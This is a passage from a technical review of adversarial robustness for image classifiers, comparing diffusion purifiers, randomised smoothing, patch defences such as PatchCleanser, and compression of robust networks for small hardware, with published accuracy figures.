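In the first tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 with WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network. They claimed gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 on ImageNet.

These figures depended on how well the attack could compute gradients through the purifier. The attacker has to apply the chain rule to every denoising step, and standard software keeps each step's intermediate results in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on a related purifier and ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps. Nie and colleagues had avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing the steps but gives only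 an approximate gradient.

Du and colleagues instead saved only the image after each step and the random noise used in that step. During the backward pass, their attack recomputes one step at a time and finds its exact gradient. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps GPU memory use constant. The table shows their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alongside earlier results for the same classifier.

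| Attack on DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method, from Nie and colleagues | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, as published | 87.50% | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rechecked by Du and colleagues | 93.33% | 61.57% |
| BPDA with EOT | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| Exact gradients with EOT | 93.33% | 42.75% |

BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, was by far the weakest attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attribute this weakness to the assumption, which is badly wrong because diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. A developer who relied on BPDA to test DiffPure would report about twice the accuracy it keeps against attacks that use exact gradients.

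The two DiffAttack rows show that testers can also overstate an attack. DiffPure is random, so the same image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Counting an attack as successful if it works on any one run makes the defence look weaker than it usually is. Du and colleagues ran each saved image through the purifier 50 times and averaged the outputs, which raised accuracy under DiffAttack by almost 15 points. Averaging also makes small tests more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one run per image, and from 55% to 58% with 50 runs.

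DiffPure's robust accuracy is 42.75%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model and about 31 points below the best adversarially trained model. The test used 510 images, so the margin of error is about four points either way. DiffPure keeps more clean accuracy than the 2018 model, but much of that advantage disappears without the 50 runs. With one run, its clean accuracy is 89.00%, compared with 87.14% for the 2018 model.

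Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 fell as well. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked it with PGD through the purification process and measured 38.71%. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and reduced this to 22%. With a wider network, accuracy fell from 44.39% to 34%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so their figures could be off by eight or nine points, but that is too little to explain the fall for ResNet-50.

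Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which had 42.15% accuracy under the same PGD attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure, not with one designed for the new purifier. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

The purifier's training data also has to include the kind of image that the device will record. Du and colleagues tested a simpler diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 after training it on different collections. Its robust accuracy was 35.48% when trained on CIFAR-10 itself, 37.89% when trained on a broader collection that includes CIFAR-10, and only 7.65% when trained on photographs of food. A maker of traffic-sign cameras would therefore need a purifier trained on road scenes.

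### Purifiers that face the same image again

In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested several purifiers with DiffHammer, an attack that looks for the random purification paths on which an image is easiest to misclassify. They also introduced FlowPure, a purifier that learns a path from one set of images to another. One version learns to turn PGD examples directly into their clean originals. The other starts from noise, as DiffPure does, and adds fresh noise along the way.

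They submitted each attacked image ten times. The average is the share of correct answers over the ten attempts, while the stricter measure counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right all ten times. The figures are for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, attacker unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, right all ten times |
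|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| FlowPure with random noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| FlowPure trained on PGD examples | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |

Three other diffusion purifiers averaged between 12.55% and 33.78% under DiffHammer. FlowPure trained on PGD examples looks best when the attacker doesn't know about it, but fails almost completely when the attacker does. Its output is not random, so the attacker can follow the gradient of a single fixed function.

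For a traffic-sign camera, the stricter measure, which requires an image to be classified correctly all ten times, matters most against a false sign, because the sign has to fool the camera in only one frame. Even without an attack, DiffPure met this measure on only 73.69% of images.

Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full access, and that adversarial training works better against such an attacker. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who know the classifier but not the purifier, because many companies use classifiers whose weights are public. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the purifier suits some online services but is risky for a device on general sale, and an attacker may not need to know which purifier the device contains.

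### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the classifier but could neither query the target system nor see its purifier. The attacker put a substitute diffusion purifier, reduced to three denoising steps, in front of the classifier and ran 40 steps of PGD through both, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. The researchers then passed the resulting images to systems that used other purifiers with the same undefended ResNet-50. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

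| Purifier in the target system | Attacks that succeed, PGD on the classifier alone | Attacks that succeed, PGD through the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Across the eight purifiers in the study, the attack through the substitute succeeded 79.5% of the time on average. Each adversarial image took 2.3 minutes to make. SSNI, a newer diffusion purifier that adjusts the noise to each image, was much easier to fool than DiffPure, so adapting the noise level does not by itself make a purifier stronger.

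Sharing a classifier made the attacker's task easier, and the study does not establish that the images would fool a system with a different classifier. But the shared classifier was not enough to make the attack work. When the attacker used a simple averaging filter as the substitute, only 7.4% of the images fooled DiffPure. The attacker also needs a substitute that behaves like a strong purifier, but can download one.

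Keeping the purifier secret, or switching at random between several, therefore offers little protection if the attacker has the classifier. In the same study, PGD examples made on one adversarially trained network fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. But that comparison changed the whole network, so it does not prove that adversarially trained systems are safer in this respect.

### Whether realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

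The strongest evidence for rebuilding images comes from Räber and colleagues. They studied learned compressors, which are neural networks that do the same job as JPEG, and found that those producing realistic pictures resisted attack better. They suggest that this is because realistic pictures resemble the images on which the classifier trained, and because the plausible details that the compressor invents, such as the texture of leaves, can cover the attacker's changes.

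One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives its robust accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The high-realism setting does better in every row, partly because its clean accuracy is higher. Its robust accuracy after 400 steps is also a larger fraction of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

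Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They contrast CRDR with an older compressor, Hyperprior, which does mask gradients. PGD using Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, while gradients from a small network trained to imitate it reduced accuracy to 0.98%. For high-realism CRDR, the true gradients gave a stronger attack than the imitation's, as expected if the true gradients were useful to an attacker. However, with CRDR at either setting, the loss around an image varied about six times as much as with the classifier alone, a sign of some masking.

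The experiment supports the claim that realism helps among compressors, but it does not establish a strong defence. Robust accuracy nearly halved between 10 and 400 steps, and the result after 400 is close to the 22% that DiffPure kept against exact gradients, although the test images differed. With the same classifier, high-realism CRDR is also about 17 points less accurate on clean images than Hyperprior. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained models, it made all of them less accurate. Invented detail is also unacceptable when a camera has to read digits on traffic signs, though it does little harm in the texture of a tree.

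### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a certificate, a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classify them all with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often.

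Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change if the attacker's perturbation has an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal number is below v, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

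The proof looks for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face. With two classes, this is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of length d moves the cloud of noisy copies d/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so the correct label's share of the vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 lowers the share of votes from 90% to 68% at worst. A perturbation of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, at which point the label may change. No classifier with the same votes does worse, so the certificate holds for any network.

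Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training when it is no larger than the attack, but smoothing uses much larger noise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 16 times a change of 8/255, so correct classification under that noise is some evidence of robustness to much smaller changes that all push the model in the same direction. The vote keeps the label stable, and the certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method, including the random numbers.

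The example's certified radius of 0.64 is small compared with the usual benchmark. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, almost three times that radius. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image changes each value by just under 3 brightness steps. To certify a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to label about 99.975% of noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1, it would need only about 96%, but noise that strong can hide the object.

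Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

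A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. On a 224×224 colour image, even a radius of 3.0 allows a change of only about 2 steps to every value. Certified accuracies are lower than the robust accuracies in benchmark tables, but a stronger attack cannot reduce a certified accuracy.

These guarantees rely on sampling, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The tester counts the votes and uses a lower limit for p_A that holds with a chosen confidence. With 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, if 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the limit is 93.3% and the radius is 0.75. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.23. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would take about 27,000 copies, all with the same label. A developer can do this in a laboratory for a set of test images, but a camera would have to run its network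 once for every copy of every frame.

The formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same votes would change its answer. Certifying robustness to other kinds of change requires other noise distributions. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that certify regions of different shapes and several proofs of smoothing's limits.

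### Denoising before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so smoothing normally requires a network trained on such images. Another option is to clean each noisy copy with a denoiser, such as a diffusion model, before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate still applies because the theorem places no conditions on f, which may even be random, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. A better denoiser raises p_A, which enlarges the radius for the same σ, but denoising adds running time to every vote.

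DiffPure already performs most of this procedure, since it adds normally distributed noise to an image, removes the noise and classifies the result. If a developer runs it many times on the same image and takes a vote, the formula also gives a certificate. With α = 0.9, dividing the noise by the factor that shrinks the image gives σ = 0.33 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if 99% of the runs agree, the radius is only about 0.39, equivalent to changing every value in the image by less than 2 brightness steps. The certificate gives no reason to expect protection at 8/255. It does not prove that attacks beyond the radius succeed, but many attacks computed with exact gradients did succeed at 8/255.

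These radii are also too small to be useful against stickers. Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum gives a perturbation of length 1. Turning a 10×10-pixel square from black to white changes 300 values and gives a perturbation of length about 17, almost six times the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

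## Finding and masking adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that covers one region of the scene. The attacker can give every pixel in that region any value, which defeats filters and certificates designed for small changes. The rest of the image is unchanged, so a device that finds and masks the patch may still recognise the object from what remains.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) optimised a single pattern to work in any scene, at many positions and angles. An attacker can print it without knowing what the camera will see, and can share the file for others to print. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) notes that such a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A related attack, LaVAN, needs to cover only about 2%, but it fails if its pattern moves even slightly. LaVAN is therefore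 better suited to an attacker who can change the image's pixels directly than to one who places a printed patch in the scene.

### Signals that give a patch away

Naseer and colleagues tested several filters against LaVAN patches on ImageNet. The attacker knew the classifier but not the filter.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 0.78% |
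| Rounding to 8 levels | 72.83% | 13.4% | 1.25% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35% | 18.14% | 2.06% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25% | 53.10% | 43.59% |
| Median smoothing, 3×3 | 70.59% | 63.90% | 59.81% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 64.57% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.37% |

Rounding and mild compression hardly helped. Median smoothing did much better, probably because these patches consist of fine noise.

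Local gradient smoothing, the method that Naseer and colleagues proposed, looks for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It measures this difference at each pixel and scales it to a number g between 0 and 1. It then divides the image into overlapping 15×15 blocks and, in every block where g averages more than 0.1, multiplies each pixel value by

1 − λg

With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with g above about 0.43 turns black.

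Digital watermarking, an earlier method, covers the region that most influences the classifier's output. With this defence, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one. In an image without a patch, the most influential region is usually the object itself, so the method covers what the classifier has to identify.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) tests whether the regions that most influence a prediction are adversarial patches. It finds these regions with Grad-CAM, cuts them out, and pastes each one onto a set of clean images to count how many change to the label predicted for the original image. It also pastes on noise of the same shape, to check whether covering that area is enough to disturb the classifier. A patch changes many labels even when the noise does not.

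SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and accepted 95.36% of clean images. These averages include two kinds of attack that require tampering with the network beforehand. If the errors were independent, a camera running at 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm more than once a second. Each check is also slow because testing a region on 100 images takes 200 extra predictions. *Jujutsu* (2021), which proposes a rival defence, adds that SentiNet raises an alarm without recovering the correct label.

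### Patches designed to avoid the signal

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking with full knowledge of both defences. They placed patches only in the corners of the image, which should have made the attack harder.

| Defence | Patch size | Attack ignores the filter | Attack includes the filter |
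|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42×42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60×60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42×42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60×60 | 45% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues reported that their filter resisted backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim. BPDA is poorly suited to attacking a filter that blackens the patch. Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the smoothing formula.

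The argument for SentiNet is stronger. Chou and colleagues tried seven attacks on its components and reported that it withstood them, because a patch faint enough to escape Grad-CAM no longer fooled the network on random images. This argument does not cover a sticker made for one particular stop sign, which never has to work on other images, and the seven attacks were the developers' own tests.

For a first check, *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches optimised on several networks at once so that they transfer to others.

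### How PatchCleanser works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks every part of the image in turn instead of looking for a signal of the patch, so the patch's appearance does not matter. The defence works with any classifier and provides a certificate of robustness.

The developer first chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step between masks and the width of each mask are

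step = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

mask width = p + step − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

The device then classifies the image as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked images.
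2. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it notes the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classifies the results.
4. If all 36 of these two-mask predictions agree, it returns their label. Otherwise, it rejects that mask's label and moves to the next dissenting mask.
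5. If it rejects every dissenting mask, it returns the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier predict "speed limit". Of 36 masks, only one hides the whole patch, and it gives "stop". Two hide part of the patch and give "yield", and the other 33 give "speed limit". The device tests a "yield" mask by adding second masks one at a time. One of them covers the patch and changes the prediction to "stop", so the device rejects "yield". When it tests the "stop" mask, the patch is already hidden and the prediction stays "stop" under every second mask, so the device returns "stop".

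Without an attack, the device usually needs only the first 36 predictions. In the example, it needs 72 if it tests the "stop" mask first, and 144 if it tests both "yield" masks before the "stop" mask. In the worst case, all 36 masks give different labels and it needs 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296. An attacker can therefore slow the device down even when the patch fails to change its answer.

Xiang and colleagues describe a variant, challenger masking, in which the worst-case number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. It takes two masks that produce different labels, applies both to the image, and discards a mask whose label differs from the new prediction. It repeats this until one label remains. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

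### Why the answer is provably right

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. Once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with that mask, so any prediction made with the patch hidden is correct, with or without a second mask.

The device can return a label in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong answer:

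- **All first-round predictions agree.** One of the masks hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the label they agree on must be correct.
- **A dissenting mask passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label. Since all the predictions agree, their label is correct.
- **Every dissenting mask fails.** If the most common label were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter. All its two-mask predictions would be correct, so it would have passed. The most common label must therefore be correct.

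To certify a test image, the developer checks every pair of masks on the clean version. With 36 masks there are 1,296 ordered pairs, or 666 if the order doesn't matter. The check needs the correct label, so the developer can run it in the laboratory but not on the road. Certified accuracy estimates how many images the device will get right under attack, but it doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular frame.

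### Accuracy and patch size

The table gives the results of Xiang and colleagues on ImageNet, using a vision transformer and 36 masks. Without the defence, the same network has 84.8% clean accuracy.

| Largest patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64×64 pixels) | Over 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112×112 pixels) | Over 80% | 20.5% |

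Against 2% patches, the best earlier certified defence had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one point at this patch size, far less than adversarial training usually does. Its certificate also covers much larger changes than randomised smoothing can, provided they stay inside one square.

About 22% of the images are classified correctly without an attack but have no certificate at 2%, so an attack on them may or may not succeed. Most of the room for improvement is in classifiers that cope better with missing regions. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs with two random squares blanked out of each image, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) continues this line of work.

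Using fewer masks saves computation but lowers certified accuracy, because each mask has to be larger. With four masks and the same 32-pixel patch, each mask would cover 128×128 pixels, about a third of the image. At the fastest setting Xiang and colleagues report, certified accuracy was 44.3% and clean accuracy 82.7%.

### Faster successors

PatchCleanser reruns the whole network for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once on the unmasked image, and the masks are applied to its output, so only the second part has to run for each mask.

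This works only if the patch's effect cannot spread through the first part of the network. In an ordinary vision transformer, every region of the image can influence every other, so a small sticker may corrupt the entire output. PatchCURE makes the first part process regions separately, such as vertical strips 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of the 14 strips in a 224-pixel image, so at least 11 stay clean. The restriction also makes the network less accurate, because each strip contains less information about the object.

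The PatchCURE tests used ImageNet, patches covering up to 2% of the image and a single workstation graphics card. PatchGuard, an older defence, also limits how much of the image each part of the network processes.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
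| PatchCURE, split halfway, wide strips | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, split at the end, wide strips | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split at the end, narrow strips | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

PatchCURE can run almost as fast as an undefended network, but its certified accuracy is then at least 14 points lower than that of the most robust PatchCleanser. The halfway split is worth using only when clean accuracy matters a great deal, because narrow strips give nearly the same certified accuracy at more than five times the speed.

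These results do not show that the method suits a small device. The fastest version with wide strips uses 362 MB of memory, and the researchers left embedded hardware to future work.

### When the assumptions fail

The certificate covers one patch of a stated shape and maximum size. It gives no guarantee against an attack that breaks any of these limits.

The 36 masks above may not fully cover a patch 33 pixels wide. If the patch starts at pixel 32, the mask starting at 0 misses its last column and the mask starting at 33 misses its first. One exposed column may be harmless, but this isn't guaranteed. If a patch is large enough that every mask leaves a useful part exposed, the attacker may be able to make all 36 predictions agree on the wrong label.

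A developer can allow for this by assuming a larger patch than expected. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed, but certified accuracy fell. A safe size is hard to choose for a moving camera, because halving the distance to a sticker quadruples its area in the image. If the network instead classifies a close crop of a sign, a sticker covering a quarter of the sign takes up roughly a quarter of the image at any distance.

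A square mask may not cover a long, thin patch, even one with the same area as a square patch it does cover. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% for squares alone to 49.8%.

A single mask may not cover two patches in different places. The device therefore has to apply masks in pairs from the start, and 36 masks make 630 pairs. Certification then has to consider up to four masks at once. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% patch. These tests of shape and number used only 500 images, so each figure could be off by about four points. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were several separate shapes, so a certificate for one square does not apply to them.

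Masks can also hide the detail that distinguishes two classes. PatchCURE, with the halfway split, had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (96.8%) and on photographs of house numbers (95.7%), but its certified accuracy against 2% patches was 70.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 33.8% on the house numbers. A mask over part of a digit can easily make an 8 look like a 3, so speed-limit signs are likely to be harder to certify than most ImageNet objects.

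### Protecting object detectors

Attacks on object detectors came soon after attacks on classifiers. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes patches that stop a detector from finding the person holding them, and later versions printed on T-shirts. A patch can also affect objects it does not touch, because detectors use the surrounding scene to interpret each object.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a small separate network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. They then trained it further on patches designed to evade it. The device blanks out the marked area before running its usual detector, which needs no retraining. The extra training took about eight hours on ten graphics cards for COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, whereas adversarially training the detector took about 32 hours per pass over the data.

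The marking network can miss part of a patch, so a second step fills in the shape. Suppose the patch is a 100×100 square and the developer allows errors of up to 30%, or 3,000 pixels. The device blanks out every 100×100 square that differs from the marked area by no more than 3,000 pixels. If the network's error is within that limit, the true patch is one of those squares and is completely blanked out.

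This guarantee does not hold if an attacker causes more errors than the limit. The practical version is even weaker because it starts with a low limit and raises it only until some square qualifies, so it may stop at the wrong square.

On COCO, a 100×100 patch reduced the detector's mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, from 49.0% to 14.4%. The defence raised the score under attack to 45.0% and did not lower it on clean images. Liu and colleagues also attacked the complete system and reported that it remained robust, but they too were testing their own defence. On photographs of real printed patches, the defence cut the rate of successful targeted attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%. Most of those patches failed even without the defence, so this result is less impressive than the one on digital patches.

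Certificates for detectors are more limited. According to Liu and colleagues, DetectorGuard provably raises an alarm when a patch hides an object but does not locate or remove the patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that name several objects in one image. A traffic-sign camera that first finds signs and then reads them could use PatchCleanser for the reading step, but the certificate would not cover a patch that stops the camera from finding the sign.

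## Fitting the defences onto small hardware

The highest robust accuracies come from networks far too large for a microcontroller. To fit a network on a small chip, a developer has to shrink it and convert it to 8-bit integers, and both steps can change how well it resists attack. Any defence that runs on the device must share its time, memory and energy with the network.

### What a smaller network gives up

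In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe and 100 million synthetic images. RobustBench also lists the same three designs trained with another 2021 recipe, which used 1 million synthetic images. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean, 100 million images | Robust, 100 million images | Clean, 1 million images | Robust, 1 million images |
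|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 87.50% | 63.38% | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 87.35% | 58.50% | 83.53% | 56.66% |

With the larger set of images, moving from the largest network to the smallest lowers robust accuracy by 7.6 points but clean accuracy by only 1.4, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy would barely notice the loss. Robust accuracy also falls faster as the network shrinks. Cutting the number of weights by a factor of seven lowers robust accuracy by 2.7 points, and a further cut by a factor of three lowers it by another 4.9, although PreActResNet-18 differs from the other two networks in design as well as size. Extra images raise the smallest network's robust accuracy by almost 2 points and its clean accuracy by nearly 4.

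Even the smallest of the three networks takes up 11 MB in 8-bit form. ResNet-8, the image classifier in the MLPerf Tiny suite, has about 78,000 weights, roughly 1/140 as many. The table covers too narrow a range of sizes to predict how robust a network that small could be.

### Pruning and distilling a robust network

A developer can train a large network and then shrink it, instead of training a small one from the start. One way to shrink it is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Ordinary pruning removes the smallest weights. This may be a poor choice for a robust network, because a weight that hardly affects the output on clean images may still matter under attack.

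HYDRA, a pruning method from 2020, chooses which weights to keep by how they affect the network's loss on adversarial examples. The developer first trains the full network adversarially and gives each weight a score. The developer then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the scores to lower that loss. The weights with the highest scores are kept, and the rest are set to zero. A final round of adversarial training adjusts the remaining weights.

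On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 pruned with HYDRA has 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. An unpruned 2019 network of the same design, also trained with extra images, has 89.69% and 59.53%. Pruning therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly, though the training recipes may differ. Dynamic Network Rewiring, which removes and restores weights during a single training run, did worse. Its pruned ResNet-18 has 40.41% robust accuracy, while a later recipe without extra images reached 52.48% on an unpruned ResNet-18.

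Pruning a large network is not clearly better than training a smaller one. Pruning 90% of the 36 million weights in a WideResNet-28-10 leaves 3.6 million, which take 3.6 MB in 8-bit form. The device also has to store their positions, and using one bit for each original weight adds 4.5 MB, for a total of about 8 MB. The unpruned PreActResNet-18 in the table takes 11 MB and has slightly higher robust accuracy than the HYDRA network, partly because its training included synthetic images. Removing scattered weights doesn't shrink the intermediate results, so it saves no SRAM, and it saves time only if the chip's software can skip the zeros. Removing whole filters saves storage, SRAM and time, but gives the developer less freedom to choose which weights to keep.

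In robust distillation, a small network (the student) learns to imitate a large robust one (the teacher). A common loss is

(1 − λ) · CE(p_S(x), y) + λ · KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x + δ))

where p_S and p_T are the class probabilities of the student and the teacher, and δ is a perturbation made against the student. The second term rewards the student for answering on the altered image as the teacher does on the original. If the teacher gives a distant sign a 70% chance of being an 80 limit and a 30% chance of being a 30 limit, the student learns that the two are easy to confuse. An ordinary label would push it towards complete certainty.

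On RobustBench, Low Temperature Distillation reached 56.94% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture. That network has about 46 million weights, so the gain of almost 4 points is weak evidence about what distillation would do for a network with 78,000 weights.

### Converting the network to 8-bit integers

An 8-bit network stores each number as an integer q between −128 and 127 and recovers an approximate value from

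value ≈ S × (q − Z)

The scale S is the gap between neighbouring levels, and Z is the integer that represents zero. If a layer's outputs range from −3 to 3, S is 6/255, or about 0.024. A perturbation that shifts one output by 0.01 either disappears in the rounding or becomes a shift of 0.024. The two effects roughly cancel over many values, as they do with a rounding filter, so there is no general reason to expect protection.

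A developer can combine this conversion with adversarial training in two ways. The simpler is to train the network adversarially in 32-bit numbers and convert it afterwards, as Miguel Costa and Sandro Pinto did in *David and Goliath*. Conversion lowered the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 82.17% to 81.76%. They then ran AutoAttack on the 32-bit version and passed the altered images to the 8-bit one. Accuracy under attack was 69.3% for the 32-bit version and 73.2% for the 8-bit version, so conversion did not destroy the protection.

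The other way is to include the rounding in training. Each forward pass rounds the numbers as the chip will, and the backward pass treats the rounding as having a slope of 1, the same approximation that BPDA uses to attack filters. This takes more work and is most useful with fewer than 8 bits. Costa and Pinto cite earlier research in which adversarially trained networks with fewer than 5 bits were more vulnerable than their full-precision versions. They also describe a training method that limits how much a change in the input can change the output, so that later layers do not magnify rounding errors.

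A developer who also prunes the network should do so before converting it, because the weights still need adjusting after pruning. The final robustness test has to use the converted network, since that is the one the device will run.

### Why direct attacks on 8-bit networks fail

An attacker who can see only a network's scores can estimate its gradient by changing one pixel value by a small amount h in each direction:

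slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Estimating the slope from the outputs at x + h and x − h is almost always useless on an 8-bit network. Suppose the input levels are 1/255 apart and h is 0.0001. Both inputs usually round to the same level, so the estimated slope is zero. If they fall on either side of a rounding threshold, the output might jump by 0.024, which gives an estimate of 120, while the average slope over a whole level is only about 6.

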